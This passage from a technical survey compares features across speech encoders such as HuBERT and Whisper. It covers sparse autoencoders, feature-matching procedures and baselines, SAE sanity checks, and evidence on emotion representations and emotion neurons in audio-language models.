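The comparisons so far either score whole layers against each other or test what a probe can decode from them. Neither approach tests claim 3, that the same individual features occur in both encoders. El Kheir and colleagues came closest by comparing single neurons, but two models can differ in every neuron and still share all their features in another basis, as in the example of the rotated square. Testing claim 3 requires a rule that chooses a basis for each encoder in the same way, and researchers now usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for this.

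### How a sparse autoencoder chooses features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the vectors from one layer of a frozen encoder. It rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect this to work. It holds that a network represents more properties than its vectors have dimensions. A network can do this if each property has its own direction and only a few properties are present at a time, so that overlaps between directions cause little interference.

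The TopK version of the SAE computes

z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is a frame's vector and b is a learned offset. The matrix W has one row per feature, so W(x − b) gives every feature a score for this frame. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The SAE then rebuilds the vector as x̂ by adding up the directions d of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimize the reconstruction loss, which is the average over all frames of

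‖x − x̂‖²

The SAE needs no labels. Because only k features can be active on each frame, it does best with directions that each explain a lot about the frames on which they are active. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) uses a dictionary of 6,144 features for HuBERT Base, whose vectors have 768 numbers, with an average of 50 features active per frame. Its SAE variant, BatchTopK, keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of frames, so a complicated frame can use more than 50 features and a simple one fewer. Older SAEs have no fixed k and instead penalize the total strength of the active features in the loss.

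A trained SAE therefore gives every feature a direction and, on each frame, an activation that measures its strength. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features from different SAEs can point in exactly the same direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together, with proportional activations. Both cases can occur even when the SAEs rebuild every vector perfectly.

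Features from two different encoders can be compared by their activations, because both encoders can process the same recording. Researchers often use the cosine between feature directions to compare two SAEs from the same layer of one model, but the cosine is meaningless between encoders. HuBERT Base and Whisper small both produce 768 numbers per frame, for example, but the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth number in the other.

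### The matching procedure

A full comparison of two encoders takes seven steps:

1. Play the same recordings to both encoders and save the vectors from one layer of each.
2. Align the frames, so that each row in one set of vectors covers the same moment as the corresponding row in the other.
3. Train one SAE on each encoder's vectors, with the same dictionary size and the same number of active features.
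4. On recordings that neither SAE has seen, compute how similar the activations are for every pair of features, one from each SAE.
5. Pair the features, either by giving each one its best match or by finding the best one-to-one assignment.
6. Count the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
7. Repeat the count for two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values, as a ceiling, and for a comparison in which nothing learned can match, as a floor.

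With two dictionaries of 6,144 features, step 4 involves nearly 38 million pairs. The usual measure is the correlation between the two activations over all frames. Suvorikova and colleagues use a version that doesn't subtract the means:

ρ = mean(z · z′) / √(mean(z²) · mean(z′²))

where z and z′ are the two features' activations. It runs from 0 for features that are never active together to 1 for features whose activations are always proportional. Aparin and colleagues ignore strength altogether and divide the number of frames on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU.

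The two ways of pairing in step 5 can produce different pairs. Suppose features A1 and A2 in one encoder have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with feature B1 in the other, and 0.7 and 0.1 with B2. Best-match pairing matches both A1 and A2 to B1. One-to-one assignment, which researchers compute with the Hungarian algorithm, maximizes the total correlation. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.7 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1.

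The difference seems small in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got nearly the same share of matched features with both methods. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the two methods selected almost identical sets of features (IoU 0.978). However, both results come from pairs of SAEs trained on similar vectors, and one-to-one assignment could matter more for encoders with very different features.

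A bigger problem is that one feature in one SAE may correspond to several in another. Suppose HuBERT's SAE has a single feature for "s" and Whisper's SAE has four, each covering the quarter of those frames where "s" comes before a different group of vowels. The IoU between HuBERT's feature and any of the four is 0.25, and if all are equally strong, ρ is √0.25, or 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, HuBERT's feature has no match, although Whisper's four features together cover the same frames.

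Researchers call this splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, two SAEs may each have a feature for nasal sounds and another feature for "m", but in one SAE the nasal feature is active for all nasal sounds, while in the other it switches off whenever the "m" feature is active.

Suvorikova and colleagues address both problems by letting each feature match several others in part, instead of pairing features one to one. They weight each feature by its average squared activation, then use optimal transport to find the way to move the weight from one model's features to the other's at the lowest total cost. Moving weight between two features costs 2(1 − ρ) per unit. In the "s" example, a quarter of the weight of HuBERT's feature would go to each of Whisper's four. This even split assumes that only those five features are involved.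 In a full dictionary, weight also moves between the other features, which can change the split. The researchers tested the method on SAEs from four language models, not on speech encoders.

Features that are active on the same frames may do different things in their networks. To test this, a researcher can remove each feature's contribution and compare how the network's output changes. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when the output depends linearly on the layer, the similarity of these effects is ρ multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after the network has transformed them, so it cannot exceed ρ. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applied an output test to matched features in DINOv2, a vision model, and found that the share of pairs passing rose from layer 6 to layer 11. It recommends reporting this share alongside the number of pairs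 with similar directions.

### What to compare the result with

Even two SAEs trained on the same vectors don't find all the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained two on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values, and 42 percent of the features had a match. So if two encoders share 30 percent of their features by the same rule, that might be a good result.

An invented example shows how to correct for this. Suppose 30 percent of features match across two encoders, 50 percent match across two seeds and 10 percent match by chance. The corrected score is

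(30 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.5

so the encoders reach half of the agreement that is attainable above chance.

The result depends heavily on what the floor includes. Shuffling one encoder's frames shows how many matches arise by chance. Under Aparin and colleagues' rule, there should be almost none. The average feature in their SAEs is active on 0.8 percent of frames (50/6,144), and two unrelated features that are each active that often would have an expected IoU of about 0.004. For their expected IoU to pass 0.5, each would have to be active on more than two-thirds of frames.

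As with whole-layer scores, shuffling doesn't correct for the shared input. Training SAEs on untrained encoders gives a stricter floor, because even those SAEs might well have matching features for silence or loudness. If 25 percent of features matched between untrained encoders in the invented example, the corrected score would fall to (30 − 25)/(50 − 25), or 0.2.

The ceiling also depends on what is retrained. Retraining the SAE on the same encoder measures only how unstable the SAE is. Retraining the encoder as well adds the variation between two runs of the same training recipe, which probably lowers the ceiling.

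### Shared dictionaries and geometry after pairing

Matching after training is not the only option. Universal SAEs learn one dictionary for several models at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, give each model its own encoder weights and its own set of directions, but all models share the same list of features. In each training step, they pick one model i at random and compute a code from its vector:

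z = TopK(Wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ))

They then use this one code to rebuild the vectors of every model j for the same input, with model j's directions Dⱼ, and add up the errors:

x̂ⱼ = zDⱼ

loss = Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − x̂ⱼ‖

If model i's code for an image consists of features 17 and 203, it must also be possible to rebuild the other models' vectors for that image from those two features. Each feature then has a direction in every model, so features don't need to be paired across models.

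Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal SAE on the final layers of three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a Vision Transformer trained to classify images. They found shared features ranging from colors and textures to parts and whole objects. Features shared by more of the models tended to be more important for rebuilding the vectors. Some shared features did not appear in SAEs trained on a single model.

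That last result could mean that joint training finds common features that separate SAEs miss, or that it creates them, since the loss rewards any feature that helps reconstruct the activations of all three models. A universal SAE is therefore a good way to look for shared features but a less neutral test of how much two models share.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* shows that the shared list of features doesn't guarantee that individual features match. It separately scores translation, which is how well one model's code rebuilds another's vectors (close to claim 2), and concept consistency, which is how well the individual features correspond (close to claim 3). On vision models, a universal SAE scored 0.731 for translation but only 0.435 for consistency, so one model's code could rebuild another's vectors reasonably well even though the two models'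 own codes for the same image differed.

The same paper's alternative, CoSAE, adds a penalty for such differences. It scored 0.732 and 0.795, although only 1% of training inputs were available as matched pairs. Crosscoders, a third kind of joint SAE, sum the codes from all models before reconstruction. They scored 0.794 for consistency with the combined code but zero when each model produced its code alone, so the high score came from summing the codes.

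In a small human study, people saw images that strongly activated a feature in one model and had to pick the set of images that strongly activated the matching feature in another. They did better when the paper's alignment scores for the features were higher, which is some evidence that the scores reflect real similarity.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) pair features from different models, then test whether the paired features have the same geometric relations to one another. A similar test for speech could check whether the difference between the features for "p" and "b" resembles the difference between those for "t" and "d" in both encoders. This could be true even if individual features rarely match exactly.

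Lan and colleagues worked with language models that divide text into the same tokens, so tokens could serve as aligned frames. They paired each feature with the most correlated feature in the other model. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs without a common keyword among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. This typically left about 20 percent of the pairs. They compared the directions of the remaining features with SVCCA and with a correlation between the two sets of pairwise distances.

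For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, while pairing the same features at random gave 0.009. The distance correlation was much lower, at 0.195, but random pairing gave less than 0.001. So the relations between features were similar, but the exact distances were much less similar, as You et al. also found for whole representations.

The random pairings make it unlikely that these scores are an artifact of dimension. However, the scores describe only a selected fifth of the pairs that already shared keywords, which limits what they mean. Pairs that matched well in activations also didn't always match well in geometry. Some sets of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA of only 0.03.

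### HuBERT and Whisper share few features under a strict rule

Among the SAE studies discussed here, only Aparin and colleagues directly matched features between speech encoders. They trained SAEs on all 12 layers of both HuBERT Base and the Whisper small encoder. Each SAE was trained on just under 2,800 hours of audio, about 40 percent speech, 45 percent music and 15 percent other sounds.

To compare the SAEs, they took 500 clips each from LibriSpeech, FSD50K (sound events) and MTG-Jamendo (music). A feature counts as matched if any feature in the other SAE has an IoU above 0.5 with it. This is best-match pairing, so several features can have the same partner. The counts below are out of 6,144 features:

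| Comparison | Audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two SAE seeds | speech | 419 | 1,768 | 2,930 | 4,295 | 3,164 |
| HuBERT, two SAE seeds | sound events | 447 | 1,395 | 2,292 | 2,725 | 1,826 |
| HuBERT, two SAE seeds | music | 363 | 1,517 | 2,537 | 3,390 | 2,267 |
| HuBERT layer and the next layer listed | speech | 92 | 258 | 453 | 1,466 | — |
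| HuBERT and Whisper | speech | 50 | 95 | 65 | 125 | 180 |
| HuBERT and Whisper | sound events | 25 | 25 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| HuBERT and Whisper | music | 44 | 29 | 15 | 10 | 6 |

Aparin and colleagues report that more than 50 percent of features remain consistent across seeds. This is true for speech in layers 10 and 12 and for music in layer 10, but in layer 1 only about 7 percent of speech features are consistent. They compared seeds only for HuBERT. For Whisper, they compared each finished SAE with the same SAE halfway through training, which is an easier test.

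At most 180 features, or 2.9 percent, match between HuBERT and Whisper. Two SAEs on HuBERT share 3,164 features in layer 12 on the same clips. If that number is the ceiling and chance matches are negligible, the two encoders reach about 6 percent of it. They have almost no matching features in the last layer for sound events and music. Relative to the ceiling, they agree most in layer 1, at 12 percent. This fits the earlier finding that encoders are most alike near the input, but the layer 1 result is based on only 50 features.

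The instability of the SAEs can't explain a gap this large in the upper layers. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from the different training data and objectives, but HuBERT and Whisper differ in too many ways for this comparison to show the cause.

Part of the gap probably comes from the matching rule. Even inside HuBERT, only 258 features of layer 4 have a match in layer 7, although layer 7 is computed from layer 4. The comparison with Whisper uses the same layer number in both encoders, but Pasad found that their phone information peaks at different depths, so HuBERT's layer 12 might have more in common with an earlier layer of Whisper. Comparing all 144 pairs of layers would test this, provided the baseline also accounted for picking the best pair.

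The rule can also reject a pair of features because of a small difference in timing. If two features detect the same short burst of sound and each is active for three frames, but one starts a frame (20 milliseconds) later, they overlap on two frames out of four. Their IoU is exactly 0.5, so they don't count as a match. Splitting also lowers the count, as do features that are never active on the test clips.

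Some evidence suggests that the encoders share more than 180 features. When Aparin and colleagues searched for features that track particular labels, they found one for laughter in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and in layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper. Both encoders also had features for sighs and sneezes. Aparin and colleagues then labeled each final-layer feature that was active mostly on one phoneme with that phoneme. On new recordings, at least one active feature had the correct label on 92 percent of frames for Whisper and 89 percent for HuBERT.

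But a shared label is a much weaker criterion than a shared activation. With about 50 features active per frame, one of them could fairly easily be labeled with the right phoneme. And two features labeled as laughter could respond to different parts of a laugh.

The phoneme information is also spread over many features. To make a classifier unable to recognize the spoken letter "A", Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features, or 19 percent of the dictionary. For other vowels, they had to remove more than 27 percent. If a vowel depends on hundreds of features, two encoders could represent it equally well even if few of their features matched one-to-one.

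### Studies that analyze encoders side by side

*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) covers more encoders but doesn't match features across them. It applies TopK SAEs to HuBERT Base, WavLM Base+, MERT and AST, a Transformer trained to tag sounds from spectrogram patches. The recordings come from VocalSet, 10 hours of exercises by 20 professional singers, and the task is to recognize ten singing techniques, such as vibrato and trill.

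The study averages each recording into one vector, so its features describe whole recordings. For each encoder, it picks the layer that works best for the task and a second one for comparison:

| Encoder | Accuracy at the better layer | Accuracy at the other layer |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 73.0% (layer 3) | 59.8% (layer 12) |
| WavLM | 72.5% (layer 1) | 55.0% (layer 12) |
| MERT | 76.2% (layer 7) | 72.5% (layer 4) |
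| AST | 82.0% (layer 12) | 81.8% (layer 6) |

These are the accuracies of linear probes on the original vectors. For each of these layers, the study trained SAEs with 2,048 features, of which 20 to 512 were active at a time. Replacing the vectors with the SAE's features changed the accuracy little until very few features were active. For AST, accuracy dropped sharply only with 20 active features.

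The study then predicted 88 acoustic measurements, such as pitch, loudness and formants, from the SAE features. These features predicted the measurements about as well as the original vectors did, but needed fewer dimensions for each one. The study acknowledges that the method partly causes this reduction, because the same information has to fit into fewer active features.

In both WavLM and HuBERT, the early layer was best at predicting pitch, while formants were among the best-predicted measurements in layer 12. The two encoders look alike here, as they do in the layer-by-layer comparisons, but this supports only claim 1. The features that predict pitch in WavLM might respond to quite different recordings from those that predict it in HuBERT.

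A researcher could easily check this by correlating the features of every pair of encoders over the 400 test recordings, then repeating with new seeds. The SAEs were all trained on the same recordings, and averaging over each recording removes any problem with frame rates, even for MERT and AST. The random floor would need particular care because, with so few recordings, some of the four million pairs of features would correlate strongly by chance.

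In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, a workshop paper at ICML 2026, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues audit seven frozen audio encoders. According to the abstract, they too analyze each encoder separately, without matching features between encoders. They train SAEs and sparse transcoders, which predict a layer's vectors from sparse features of the previous layer. The transcoders explained up to 99.8 percent of the variance in the next layer, but the correlation between explained variance and how clearly the features corresponded to single sound classes was only 0.123. A sparse model can therefore reproduce an encoder's computation almost perfectly without producing features that a person could name.

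Their results on noise matter more for matching. When they corrupted the audio, Whisper small's vectors kept nearly the same direction, but the features that a classifier relied on stopped being active. Whisper had the largest drop in classification score of the seven. If one encoder's features can fail to match between a recording and a noisy copy of it, results from clean audiobooks may not hold for ordinary speech.

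They also found that CLAP-HTSAT, an encoder that matches sounds with text, concentrated the evidence for each label in about eight features on average. The speech encoders spread it over many more features, each of which responded to several things. This agrees with the vowel result from Aparin and colleagues and suggests that one-to-one matching may be harder for speech encoders than for some other audio models.

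*Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Parra, 2025) studied only HuBERT. It found that a small group of features whose activations varied strongly aligned consistently with phonetic events.

| Study | Encoders | Unit of analysis | Matches features between encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aparin and colleagues | HuBERT, Whisper | frame | yes |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* | HuBERT, WavLM, MERT, AST | recording | no |
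| Batra and colleagues | seven audio encoders, including Whisper and CLAP-HTSAT | — | no |
| Parra | HuBERT | — | no |

### Do sparse autoencoders find real features?

All of this assumes that SAEs recover the features an encoder uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this assumption on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data vector by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features and 20 active at a time, the ideal settings for this data.

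In the more realistic version, some directions occurred much more often than others. Each of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance in the vectors, but three of them, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions. TopK recovered 43 percent. All four found mainly the most frequent directions. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

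This matters for the audio studies because Aparin and colleagues used BatchTopK. They chose it over TopK because it gave slightly better reconstruction and sparsity, but in the artificial data, SAEs with equal reconstruction could differ greatly in how many true features they found. The singing study used TopK. The test may be harsher than the conditions in either study, since it had 32 features per dimension and Aparin and colleagues had eight. But the test's directions occurred independently, whereas properties of speech such as loudness and pitch often occur together, which should make them harder to separate.

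Real models come with no list of true features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones, both trained on language models. In one partly random version, the directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In the other, training could move each direction only if its cosine with the starting value stayed at 0.8 or higher.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Softly frozen SAE |
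|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Can a language model predict activations from a short description? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Does the best single feature identify a concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Can swapping features change one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If nearly random directions do this well, good scores on these tests can't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. Practical successes with speech encoders can't show it either. Aparin and colleagues reduced Whisper's false detections of speech in non-speech recordings from 37 to 11 percent by adjusting 100 features, while the word error rate rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. A partly random dictionary might have allowed the same improvement.

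"Nearly random" needs some qualification, because a cosine of 0.8 fixes only 64 percent of a direction's squared length and leaves training free to use the other 36 percent. SAEs with completely fixed directions did clearly worse, explaining 58 percent of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on swapping facts, where ordinary SAEs at the same settings scored 0.72 to 0.74. Training the directions therefore helps, though less than the usual scores suggest.

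Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method. They note that mathematicians already knew sparse reconstruction need not have a unique solution. Lan and colleagues partly avoid this problem, since they expect the arrangement of features to match even where individual features differ between SAEs. Bangachev and colleagues find that sparse features from two models often align better than the original vectors, which also suggests that SAEs pick up something the models share.

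Agreement between seeds is a separate check that the four tests don't include. Two SAEs with random, unrelated directions would not be expected to be active on the same frames, so the 4,295 matches in HuBERT's layer 10 are hard to explain unless the SAEs learned something from the encoder. The evidence is much weaker in layer 1, where an SAE shared 1,532 features with its own half-trained version but only 419 with an SAE from another seed. This suggests that the starting values had a lasting influence on the result. Stable features can still be wrong, because both SAEs might combine two properties into one feature if the two usually occur together in the training audio.

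For claim 3, these doubts apply more to mismatches than to matches. If features in two separately trained encoders are active on the same frames much more often than features in untrained encoders, the agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of the SAEs. A missing match is harder to interpret, because either SAE may have missed the feature, split it or merged it with another. Rare features are the most likely to be missed, and a slight tremor in the voice could easily be one of them.

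By this standard, claim 3 has little support for HuBERT and Whisper so far. The 180 matches in the last layer have not been compared with an untrained baseline, so some may be simple detectors of silence or loudness. The thousands of features without a match show that the two SAEs divide up the sound differently, but not that either encoder lacks the other's features. HuBERT and WavLM would be a good pair to test next because they share a design and a source of labels. If even they matched poorly, the more likely cause would be the method rather than the encoders.

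## Is there a common emotion basis?

A common emotion basis would be a set of emotion features with a counterpart in every speech encoder. If HuBERT had one feature for a tense voice and another for a tearful one, WavLM, Whisper and MERT would each have counterparts active on the same recordings. To test this, researchers would have to apply a matching procedure like the one in the previous section to emotional speech.

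Nobody seems to have tested whether any two of the six encoders share an emotion basis. The comparison of HuBERT with Whisper by Aparin and colleagues comes closest, but for laughter and sighs it shows only that both have features with the same label. The rest of the evidence is indirect and consists of emotion scores for several encoders, experiments that train a classifier on one kind of recording and test it on another, and studies of neurons and sparse features inside larger systems that contain a speech encoder.

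Most of these studies sort emotions into categories such as anger and sadness. Researchers also describe emotions by arousal (how activated the speaker is) and valence (how pleasant the emotion is). Anger and joy both have high arousal but opposite valence, while calm and sadness both have low arousal.

### Emotion scores and best layers

Claim 1, that the same information can be read from every encoder, holds up fairly well for emotion. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, froze several encoders, averaged the vectors over each utterance and trained the same small classifier on each encoder's averages. The training data came from six corpora with about 66 hours of speech. These are the accuracies in percent:

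| Encoder | MELD | RAVDESS | ESD | EmoDB | Emo-Emilia | TWIN-SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 46.0 | 70.0 | 80.1 | 53.0 | 34.4 | 32.9 |
| WavLM | 44.6 | 61.9 | 77.4 | 64.2 | 35.6 | 34.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 37.4 | 23.6 | 21.8 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 25.6 |
| Whisper | 49.6 | 62.3 | 84.5 | 68.8 | 50.5 | 47.3 |

MELD contains scenes from the television series *Friends*, and in RAVDESS and ESD people perform fixed sentences in different emotions. The classifiers had been trained on other recordings from these three corpora. The last three corpora were new to the classifiers. EmoDB is acted German speech, Emo-Emilia is multilingual, and TWIN-SER is synthetic speech whose tone contradicts its words.

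HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper are fairly close on the three familiar corpora, but wav2vec 2.0 is barely better than guessing on ESD, where always giving the same answer would score about 20 percent. Wav2vec 2.0 must encode some information about emotion, because in the WavLM paper it came within three points of HuBERT and WavLM at recognizing emotion. The choice of layer may explain the difference, since the WavLM paper used a weighted sum of all layers and the top layers of wav2vec 2.0 perform poorly on emotion.

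*Exploring Acoustic Similarity in Emotional Speech and Music via Self-Supervised Representations* shows how much the layer matters. The study trained a linear classifier on each layer of three Base-size encoders, using RAVDESS recordings of actors who spoke and sang the same sentences in six emotions:

| Encoder | Speech: best layer | Speech: worst layer | Song: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 79.8% (layer 5) | 47.8% (layer 12) | 81.3% (layer 3) |
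| HuBERT | 85.2% (layer 6) | 71.9% (layer 1) | 80.8% (layers 4 and 5) |
| MERT | 76.9% (layer 5) | 59.1% (layer 12) | 84.7% (layer 5) |

wav2vec 2.0 does far worse than HuBERT when only their last layers are compared, but at their best layers the gap on speech is about five points, or 11 of roughly 200 test recordings. The random split puts the same actors in the training and test data, so the classifiers could learn how each actor performs anger.

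Peng and Nuchged (*Represented but Ignored*, 2026) used a stricter test. They tested each classifier only on speakers who were not in its training data, and they ran the same procedure on untrained networks for comparison. HuBERT Large, WavLM Large and Whisper large-v3 clearly beat their untrained versions. Peng and Nuchged also tested three audio-language models with Whisper-type encoders, using four equally common emotions. Classifiers using the encoders' output vectors reached 79 to 92 percent accuracy on two acted corpora and 69 to 72 percent on a third, VESUS.

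These scores were 28 to 35 points above those of the untrained networks, so the untrained networks must have scored at least 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. An untrained network evidently preserves some information about emotion, probably because angry voices tend to be louder than sad ones.

A study that matches emotion features would also need a way to choose layers. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) describes one method for HuBERT Large, WavLM Large and Whisper medium. It scores the dimensions of every layer on 30,000 utterances, averages the scores within each layer, and uses the averages to select a layer for emotion. None of these comparisons includes w2v-BERT, so even claim 1 is less certain for that encoder.

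### From speech to song

Claim 2 would mean that two encoders arrange emotional recordings in the same way. These emotion studies don't report CKA or neighbor overlap between encoders, but the speech and song study has a cruder substitute. For each emotion, it measured how far the spoken recordings lie from the sung ones inside each encoder, using the Fréchet audio distance. This measure treats the two sets of vectors as clouds and compares their centers and shapes:

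distance = ‖μₛ − μₘ‖² + tr(Σₛ + Σₘ − 2√(ΣₛΣₘ))

Here μₛ and μₘ are the average vectors for speech and song, Σₛ and Σₘ are their covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and MERT ranked the emotions the same way. Speech and song were closest for anger and fear, followed by happiness, sadness, neutral and calm. This is some evidence for claim 2, especially as MERT was trained on music and the other two on audiobooks.

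But two encoders can rank six distances similarly and still arrange the individual recordings differently. The ranking also runs roughly from high arousal to low. Angry speech and angry singing may both be loud and high-pitched, in which case almost any network would place them close together. The study did not include an untrained network for comparison. The distances also changed differently with depth across encoders, growing toward the last layer in HuBERT and MERT but shifting from the middle layers onward in wav2vec 2.0.

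The study then tested whether training on song helps with speech, and vice versa. The researchers kept each encoder frozen, added small trainable modules, and trained these on one kind of recording and then the other. The scores below are percentages:

| Encoder | Speech only | Song, then speech | Song only | Speech, then song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 79.8 | 87.7 |
| HuBERT | 88.2 | 93.1 | 91.6 | 91.1 |
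| MERT | 85.2 | 82.8 | 91.6 | 93.6 |

The study concludes that the first stage always helps the two speech encoders, but the table shows one tie and one small loss. With simpler classifiers, both encoders gained about 1 to 7 points. MERT's results were mixed. It lost two points on speech after training on song, but gained 11 with one of the simpler classifiers.

These gains suggest that emotional speech and song share cues that an encoder preserves. The gains may also come from the actors, since the same 23 people recorded the same sentences in both sets, and the first stage lets the modules learn their voices. Either way, the transfer happens within one encoder at a time, so HuBERT and MERT could each have a direction that separates anger from calm in both speech and song without the two directions matching on individual recordings.

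### From Chinese to German

Geng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, ran a similar test with two wav2vec 2.0 Base models, one pretrained on Chinese and the other on German. They trained classifiers on each encoder's best layer to recognize anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, with 1,600 utterances per language:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Chinese encoder | German encoder |
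|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | 91.4% | 84.2% |
| German | German | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| English | English | 65.5% | 62.4% |
| Chinese | German | 62.8% | — |
| German | Chinese | — | 52.2% |

The first three rows support claim 1. The two encoders perform almost equally well on German, although only one was trained on German speech. The last two rows show that a classifier loses 29 to 47 points when the language changes and the encoder stays the same. So German emotions are easy to classify from the Chinese encoder's features, but the directions that separate them are not quite the same as those that separate Chinese emotions.

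The difference may have more to do with the recordings than with the languages. All the German data comes from one professional actor, so a classifier can reach 98.9 percent by learning how he sounds when angry. Much of what it learns doesn't help with ten Chinese speakers. English is also harder to classify even when the classifier is trained and tested on the same English corpus, probably because those recordings are improvised conversations.

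People handled the change of language better than the classifiers did. Six Chinese listeners who knew no German scored 79.5 percent on Chinese and 73.3 percent on German, and six German listeners who knew no Chinese scored 91.7 percent on German and 82.6 percent on Chinese. These figures are rough because there were only 48 sentences per language. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the listeners had heard thousands of voices and the classifiers were trained on one corpus. Still, the results suggest that the recordings contain cues to emotion that work across languages and that the classifiers didn't learn to rely on.

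### Emotion neurons in audio-language models

The most relevant work on claim 3, that encoders share individual features, concerns audio-language models, which are language models that can take in sound. A small network called a projector converts a speech encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can process like words, and the language model then answers questions about the recording.

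Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, searched for these neurons in the language-model part of three such systems. They had each model name the emotion in a set of recordings, kept the recordings it labelled correctly, and measured how often each neuron was active during each emotion. One of their selection rules scores a neuron by the gap between its highest and second-highest rates. A neuron that is active 40 percent of the time for anger, 25 percent for happiness and less for everything else scores 0.15 for anger and zero for all other emotions.

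They then set the top 0.5 percent of neurons for each emotion to zero and measured the change in accuracy, averaged over three corpora:

| Model | Same emotion | Other emotions | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −13.5 points | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.7 points | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.6 points | +0.7 | −0.1 |

So each model has a small group of neurons that it needs to recognize anger but not sadness. Amplifying the neurons for an emotion raised accuracy on that emotion by 2 to 3 points. But the results depend heavily on how the neurons are selected. When the researchers selected the neurons most often active during an emotion, Audio Flamingo 3 lost 34.6 points on that emotion and 35.3 on the others, so it must have needed those neurons for the whole task.

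In all three models, the emotion neurons cluster in the first layer, in layers 6 to 8 and in layers 19 to 22 of the 28. This looks like convergence between independent systems, but the systems aren't independent. Peng and Nuchged list the parts of four audio-language models:

| Model | Speech encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Whisper-type | 28 layers |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers |
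| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Whisper large-v3, frozen | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Conformer | 32 layers |

Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni both have a Whisper-type encoder and a language model from the Qwen2.5 family, so similar emotion neurons in the two could come from either source. The list doesn't cover Kimi-Audio, but its decoder also has 28 layers. Neurons in a language model are only indirect evidence of what speech encoders share. The language model was trained on text about anger, and it would probably have neurons for the word "angry" whatever encoder came before it.

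*Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) identified emotion neurons in Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni, first using speech and then using pictures of faces. The two sets partly overlapped. Changing the neurons found with speech affected how the models recognized emotions in faces, and vice versa. Both effects were stronger than those of changing random neurons. A picture of a face has no loudness or pitch, so some of these neurons must respond to more than sound. They may represent emotion in general, or they may only prepare an answer such as "angry", which is correct for both an angry voice and an angry face.

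### Different neurons for different languages

In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) used the same gap rule to select emotion neurons separately for eight languages in four audio-language models. Within a model, the IoU between the sets for two languages was mostly below 0.10, with a few pairs around 0.15. An IoU of 0.10 means that two equal-sized sets share 18 percent of their members.

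This overlap is small but far above chance, since two random sets that each contain 0.5 percent of all neurons have an expected IoU of about 0.0025. Across all neurons, scores also correlated between languages, mostly at 0.10 to 0.25 in Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio and at up to 0.6 in MiniCPM-o. A cutoff at the top 0.5 percent hides some of this agreement, because a neuron that ranks just above the cutoff in one language and just below it in another counts as a mismatch.

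To separate the shared part from the rest, the researchers split each neuron's activation rate into a sum:

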